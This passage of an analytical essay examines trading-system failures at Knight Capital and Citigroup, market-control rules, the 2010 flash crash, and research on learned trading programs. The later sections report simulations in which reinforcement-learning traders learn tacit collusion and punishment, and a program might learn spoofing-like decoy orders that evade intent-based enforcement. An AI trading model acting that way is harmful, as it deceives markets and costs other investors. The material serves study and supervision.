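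In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers. One technician missed a server, and nobody checked the work because no written procedure required a check.

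The programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

Senior staff soon noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each position came from.

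Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price didn't help, partly because it didn't cover orders that had arrived before the opening.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

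Knight's final loss of $460 million, spread over the 45 minutes in which the orders were going out, averages roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC's order doesn't show how the loss actually grew, but if it had grown evenly, an automatic limit of $10 million would have stopped the router after about a minute and saved some $450 million. A limit that valued Knight's holdings at market prices might have triggered late, because in 37 of the shares Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

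A position limit would have been more dependable. Purchases and short sales together grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost 7 per cent of that smaller position, as it eventually did on the full one, the error would have cost about $7 million. The limit would have had to count purchases and short sales separately, because the difference between them was only $350 million.

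Knight already had controls that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when losses reached a set level, but it had none for the router. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after an exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

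Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes Citigroup's error almost minute by minute. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

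The trader checked one field, which should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. A window then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft warnings with a click. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last window that correctly showed the remaining value as about $196 billion.

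| Stage | What stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | 58 orders | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 orders | $189 billion |
| Controls that suspend orders during trading | 242 orders | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which also limited the damage. The trader noticed a strange position and cancelled everything 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

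The missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London had only a soft block at $100 million, and because the data feed had failed, it displayed a warning that the value could not be found. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody had reviewed it since.

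Two teams that should have caught the error missed it. The desk covering for absent colleagues failed to act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, the desk was making phone calls to find out why. According to the PRA, the second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them.

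The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. The firm added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion, cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent. The new limits would have stopped this basket, but $4 billion is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A single extra zero would have produced a $580 million basket, which the new basket limit would allow.

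### What machine learning adds

Knight's router ran old hand-written code, and Citigroup's algorithm carried out a mistaken instruction as designed, so machine learning caused neither failure. The same controls would limit a machine-learning model's mistakes, provided they stay outside the model, as FMSB says they do in current trading systems.

Learned models are harder to supervise because staff may not know what normal behaviour looks like. Knight's customers had asked for a definite number of shares, so software could have compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. When a model sets the amount to trade, there is no requested number to check its orders against. If it suddenly sells everything it bought yesterday, it may be responding correctly to news, or it may be reacting to a broken data feed. Staff can read hand-written code to find out whether a programmer intended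 the order, but FMSB concedes that it may not be possible to trace an advanced model's output back to particular inputs.

Operators at Yokkaichi could telephone a colleague when the controller made a move they didn't understand. A trading desk may have only seconds, so the firm should decide in advance when to stop the algorithm before investigating. If stopping for a minute costs $50,000 in missed trades, and a fault would lose $10 million a minute, as Knight's did, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.5 per cent.

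Some faults stay within every limit. Suppose a retrained model is slightly worse and loses $25,000 a day on average. If its daily results have a standard deviation of $100,000, it will rarely trigger a daily loss limit of $300,000. It would take about 43 trading days ((1.645 × 100,000 / 25,000)²) to distinguish the average loss from bad luck at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and by then the model would have lost over a million dollars. Comparing its forecasts with outcomes would probably reveal the fault sooner, because the model makes many forecasts a day.

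In FMSB's scenario of two bond dealers whose agents keep learning from their own trades, an agent may also treat a price rise that it caused as a signal to buy more. It might also learn that placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancelling them helps its real orders to trade. This resembles spoofing, the banned practice of placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they trade. Each order could have an acceptable price and size, so the firm would have to look for the pattern across many orders.

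FMSB argues that AI trading carries the same types of risk as any highly automated strategy. I think that is right about the losses, since a hand-written program can also lose money slowly or chase its own price moves. But FMSB understates how much longer it may take, with AI, to decide that something is wrong.

### The rules in America and Europe

The SEC adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to a market, including when a customer trades through that access. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to block duplicate orders, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker sets its own thresholds. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement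 action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

The European rules in RTS 6 are more specific. Besides testing, they require price collars, maximum order values and volumes, message limits and the control on repeated execution. Firms must also monitor trading in real time and have a kill switch. The non-binding ESMA briefing explains how supervisors should read these rules. The rules still apply when a person approves each order, if a program chose the order's price, size or timing. Traders must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

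ESMA says firms should consider testing an algorithm again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It also says that algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must understand in general how they work. FMSB expects there to be practical limits to explaining complex models and would rather firms monitored their outputs. Firms with such models may struggle to meet ESMA's expectation that they be explainable.

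### What supervisors have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many enforced these controls on an internal server that no order could bypass. The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a control, or had compliance staff who barely understood how it worked. Some simulation tests covered too few market conditions, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a poor understanding of how those algorithms had been developed. The FCA required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement, known as attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

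ESMA and national supervisors carried out a similar review in 2024, prompted by the sudden fall in Nordic share prices that coincided with Citigroup's error. Most firms had built the required controls into their trading, but ESMA found that firms set and managed these controls very differently, and not always robustly.

The FCA's finding that all ten firms had adequate controls is useful but limited evidence. Its reviewers relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings, and the report doesn't mention sending faulty orders through any firm's systems. Before Knight's failure, its staff had also carried out a self-assessment. They listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied with the market-access rule, but they did not ask what would happen if the router went wrong. A firm can test this by feeding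 a deliberately faulty basket through a copy of its whole trading system, with one data feed switched off and the usual staff on duty, and timing how long the orders take to stop.

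## What happens when trading algorithms react to one another

A firm can test its own controls by sending a faulty basket through a copy of its trading system, but the copy doesn't include other firms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program sells $50 million of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, whenever the index has fallen 2 per cent in a day. A sale of that size lowers the price by 0.05 per cent, so the firm's tests correctly show that the program hardly affects the market on its own. But if 40 firms run similar programs, they sell $2 billion between them and the price falls by about another 2 per cent. That may set off other programs that sell after a 4 per cent fall. No firm can test the 40 programs together, because it doesn't have the others' code.

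### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The sell program at the centre of their account followed a simple fixed rule.

At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about Greece's debts, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth $4.1 billion. The report doesn't name the investor, but the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney (2010). The investor's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to a passage of the report reprinted by Mother Jones (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell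 Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the investor could have negotiated a single block sale or managed the orders by hand. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position for seconds or less, bought many of the first contracts. They soon tried to sell them, but there were few other buyers, so they sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

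The sell program set its pace by trading volume, so this reselling made it sell faster. Under a 9 per cent rule, if 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because further trades would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose, even though the sell program kept running until about 2:51. The program alone therefore can't explain the fall, and it did most harm when other traders were also trying to sell.

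The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares. In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) described how arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, carried it to other venues within minutes. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading because prices had moved so far, which protected each firm but also removed buyers. Some sell orders met placeholder bids of one cent, which market makers had never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from pre-fall prices.

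In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, both that day and on other days. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The 2010 report doesn't mention him, and economists disagree about how much his orders contributed.

### What exchange halts can and cannot do

American exchanges now keep the price of each share within a moving band. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes. For most of the day, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous close also stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

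A halt gives people time to check whether a price is a mistake and lets buyers who weren't watching send orders, but it can't make anyone buy. If the asset has really lost value, its price will fall again when trading resumes. A slow fall may not trigger a halt, because the average used to set the price band moves down with the price.

Trading halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Market makers had trouble pricing a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall in its main index and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors had a reason to sell before the market closed. Falls of 7 per cent ended trading on two of the first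 four days, and the authorities suspended the system.

### Learning to hold back

Price bands do not protect against programs that trade too little and so keep prices from moving as far as they should. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which programs trade this way.

In each round, a new asset has a random true value, which everyone learns at the end. Two informed traders know it in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A further group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders and sets the price, weighing the risk of a wrong price against the cost of holding the asset. Each informed trader earns

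(true value − price) × quantity bought.

Both informed traders earn more if both limit their trading. Suppose, using invented figures and assuming no noise traders, that a share usually costs $50, the informed traders know it is worth $51, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1 cent.

| Behaviour | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 each | $50.67 | $11,111 each |
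| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 25,000 each | $50.50 | $12,500 each |
| One holds back and the other doesn't | 25,000 and 37,500 | $50.63 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

Each trader is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. People in a cartel usually deal with this by talking and by threatening to punish cheats. The researchers replaced the two traders with reinforcement-learning programs that couldn't communicate. Each program kept a table of estimated values *Q*, with one entry for every combination of a situation and an order size. After each round it updated the entry it had used:

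new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + γ × best *Q* in the next situation).

The number α sets how much the latest result counts, and γ discounts later profits, as in the water-tank experiment. The situation consisted of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. The programs mostly chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest *Q*.

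When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news, the programs earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would. That was about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. The programs had learned to trade cautiously if the price had moved moderately in the previous round, and aggressively if it had moved a lot. A program that bought too much therefore pushed up the price and was punished by a costly round of competition.

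The programs learned this from their own profits, without reasoning about their rivals. Early on, large orders looked best because the rival was often trading at random. Once both programs were placing large orders all the time, profits fell, and so did the programs' estimates of what those orders would earn. Small orders then began to look better after moderate price moves, and placing them led to further moderate moves.

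The researchers tested this explanation by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order 0.25 per cent the size of a program's usual order had no effect, but after one of 2.5 per cent or more, both programs traded aggressively in the next round. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs used the price to police each other.

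**Avoiding large orders.** When there is a lot of noise trading, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did. The same is true when few investors ignore news, because informed traders then have to be cautious and noise dominates the price. The programs still earned extra profits, but now by avoiding large orders after unlucky losses. If noise traders happened to buy when a program placed a large order, the program overpaid and sharply lowered its estimate for large orders. It then stopped placing them, so the estimate was never corrected, even though the loss was due to chance. A lucky gain had no lasting effect, because the program repeated the order until the estimate came down.

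When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively in this setting, the other didn't react. They call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". In both settings the market became less liquid and prices reflected the true value less accurately. In the quiet market, the investors who ignored news bore nearly all the losses. In one noisy market, they bore about four-fifths and the noise traders bore the rest.

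### Runs on a simulated fund

Giving up too soon can also hurt the programs themselves. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the full study behind the European Central Bank's May 2026 bulletin, put AI investors in a fund with 50 equal shares. Thirty of the investors could redeem early for a payment of 1 each. To pay it, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, so each redemption hurt those who stayed. If *W* investors redeemed, each of the others received

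2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ, which is more than redeeming pays if θ is above 0.5. If all 29 other active investors redeem, staying is better only if θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, an investor should do whatever the others do, so either a full run or no run is possible in theory.

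The researchers compared reinforcement-learning programs, trained for 500,000 rounds, with DeepSeek's R1 language model, which received a description of the game and made one decision. Each of the 30 language-model investors was a separate copy. In one variation, θ became the probability that the fund paid out in full. If it didn't, investors who stayed got nothing. This change kept the average return the same, so it shouldn't have affected investors who care only about averages. In another variation, each investor received a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

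| What investors faced | Learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Known θ, no default | All redeemed below about 0.56 and all stayed above it | All redeemed below 0.5, all stayed above 0.76, and they split in between |
| Known θ, possible default | Nearly all redeemed, even at many values well above 0.76 | Almost no change |
| Private estimates of θ, no default | Too many redeemed when the estimates were poor | Most switched at about 0.57, as theory predicts |

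With these settings, a learning program can easily underestimate the value of staying. When θ = 0.9 and all the others are redeeming, staying is still worth 1.18 on average, against 1 for redeeming. The programs gave each new result a weight of 0.1, so a default cut the estimated value of staying by a tenth. Two defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.18 to 0.96, and the program then redeems except when it experiments. With a weight of 0.01, it would take 17 defaults in a row. A firm's choice of weight may therefore affect how readily its program joins a run.

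The language models avoided this because they worked out the average return from the description instead of learning from a series of losses. They did worse in the middle range, where some copies expected the rest to stay and some expected a run. The private estimates helped because they gave every copy a reason to use the same kind of rule, redeeming only when its own estimate fell below a threshold.

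### From simulations to real markets

The trading programs and markets in both studies are far simpler than real ones. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one round a second during market hours, that would take about 3.5 to 8,500 years, and few real assets reveal their true value that often.

A faster algorithm weakens this objection. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer kind of learning program in a simulated market where two companies sell products. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about two trading days at one round a second. In 36 per cent of simulations, the learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. But demand in that market had no randomness, and in Dou and colleagues' market, noise stopped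 punishment through the price from working. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, also reports that some earlier results didn't hold when noise was added, and suggests that collusion may be harder to sustain among programs that explore more.

Firms can also train in simulators, as Dou and colleagues point out, but a firm's simulator contains its guesses about rivals, not their actual programs. Two programs trained separately would probably have to keep learning in the live market before they could punish each other. A program can learn to avoid large orders too strongly even without a rival, so this second route to collusion seems more plausible for firms that train alone.

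The simulations used between two and nine traders, and the extra profits generally shrank as more joined. There is some evidence from other designs. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) models a moderately large number of learning traders and finds behaviour that resembles collusion. It also cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers using deep reinforcement learning settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

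Nobody in these simulations supervises the programs or looks for a better one. A trading firm would do both, and if its rivals were too cautious, its more aggressive program would take some of their profit. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that firms may avoid better algorithms because rivals would copy them until nobody earned much. This is hard to believe, because trading firms already compete this way, and the first to improve keeps the gain until the others catch up. The same version accurately describes the work as a proof of concept. The simulations show that learned collusion is possible, but there is no public proof that it has happened in a securities market.

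### When shared models lead to herding

Trading programs don't have to learn from each other to make the same mistake. Suppose 100 funds each trade too much or too little because of forecasting errors, typically by $10 million. If the errors are independent, most cancel out and the combined error is typically $100 million. In general it is

*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*),

where *s* is the typical error of one fund, *n* the number of funds and *r* the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the combined error is about $550 million. If all the funds make the same error, it is $1 billion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a market can cope with many naive traders if their errors are independent, but perhaps not if they rely on similar data or the same model.

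Reliance on shared data disrupted markets before language models did any trading. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes and regained it once the agency denied the story. Similar holdings can also spread losses. In August 2007, many funds that used mathematical models to choose shares suffered large losses over a few days, while the market as a whole moved little. Most likely, one fund sold in a hurry and drove down the prices of shares that the others also held.

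Funds that use the same model don't always herd. In the fund experiment, 30 copies of one language model with identical instructions split when theory allowed two answers and acted together when it allowed only one. Shared models are therefore most dangerous when the information they receive points clearly in one direction, the funds hold similar assets, and the funds all act before other buyers can respond, as could happen after a false news story.

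The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 set these risks against possible benefits, finding that AI may improve risk management, add liquidity and help firms and authorities monitor markets. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, also lists better risk management among the potential benefits. These gains are plausible, because a market maker with better forecasts can quote buying and selling prices that are closer together, and a fund that spots a dangerous position early can reduce it gradually. But liquidity on ordinary days doesn't guarantee buyers in a crisis. During the flash crash, trading volume was enormous, but very few people were willing to hold what they bought. The IMF also warned that AI could make markets faster and more volatile under stress.

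### What a supervisor could test

Supervisors can see things that no single firm can, because they can demand data from all of them.

| What to measure | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much firms' holdings overlap | Who would have to sell the same assets | Holdings that become similar only in a crisis |
| Which firms share a model or data supplier | A common source of errors | Different models that learned the same pattern |
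| How quickly programs cancel their quotes after a shock | Liquidity that disappears under stress | Slow selling over several days |
| How programs respond when a test makes one of them trade aggressively | Learned punishment | Programs that have simply given up large orders |

The last test would need copies of the firms' programs and a simulated market to run them in. The supervisor could also check for excessive caution by calculating the most profitable order in that market and comparing it with what each program does.

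A market-wide stress test works in rounds. The supervisor gives all the firms the same shock and asks what each would buy or sell. It adds up the orders, estimates their effect on prices, and sends the new prices back for another round. In the example of the 40 programs, the first round would reveal the $2 billion of sales that none of the firms' own tests could show. The Bank of England ran an exercise of this kind with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms and published the results in November 2024. It wasn't about AI, and it relied on firms' accounts of what they would do. With learned programs, the supervisor would do better to run them, since their owners may not know how they would react. Language models need repeated runs with varied instructions, because their economic decisions are easy to alter, according to a Federal Reserve staff paper reported by Investment Executive.

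Authorities have so far done more monitoring than testing. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions, and that a program might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, set out indicators for monitoring AI use and found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. No authority appears to have published the results of a market-wide test of learned trading programs. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which halt trading on an exchange, to help protect against AI-driven runs, but these wouldn't stop investors from redeeming shares directly from a fund.

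### Manipulation without intent

Under American futures law, placing an order and then cancelling it is spoofing only if the trader meant to cancel it when placing it. Prosecutors usually prove this intent from what people wrote or said. At the 2015 trial in which a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, the programmer who had built his software testified about the decoy orders Coscia had wanted. If developers trained a reinforcement-learning program only to maximise profit and it discovered the same tactic, a prosecutor could show the pattern of orders but might find nobody who had intended it.

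Competition law has a similar gap. Dou and colleagues say enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and their programs showed neither. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement. He is right about ordinary usage, and his objection is strongest where the programs merely stopped placing large orders. But the behaviour still gives other investors worse prices.

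The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about a price, so a regulator can act against a learned spoofing pattern based on its effect. Even this rule is hard to apply to algorithms that learn to trade cautiously, because a trader who buys 25,000 shares instead of 33,333 sends no false signal, and the law doesn't oblige anyone to trade on everything they know.

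A firm's own records could fill part of the gap. If its staff find that a program has learned to spoof and leave it running, prosecutors have much better evidence of intent or recklessness. But if the rule punishes firms only for what they knew, they have a reason not to look. Supervisors would have to require firms to check for spoofing and keep the results, so that failing to check would itself be a breach.
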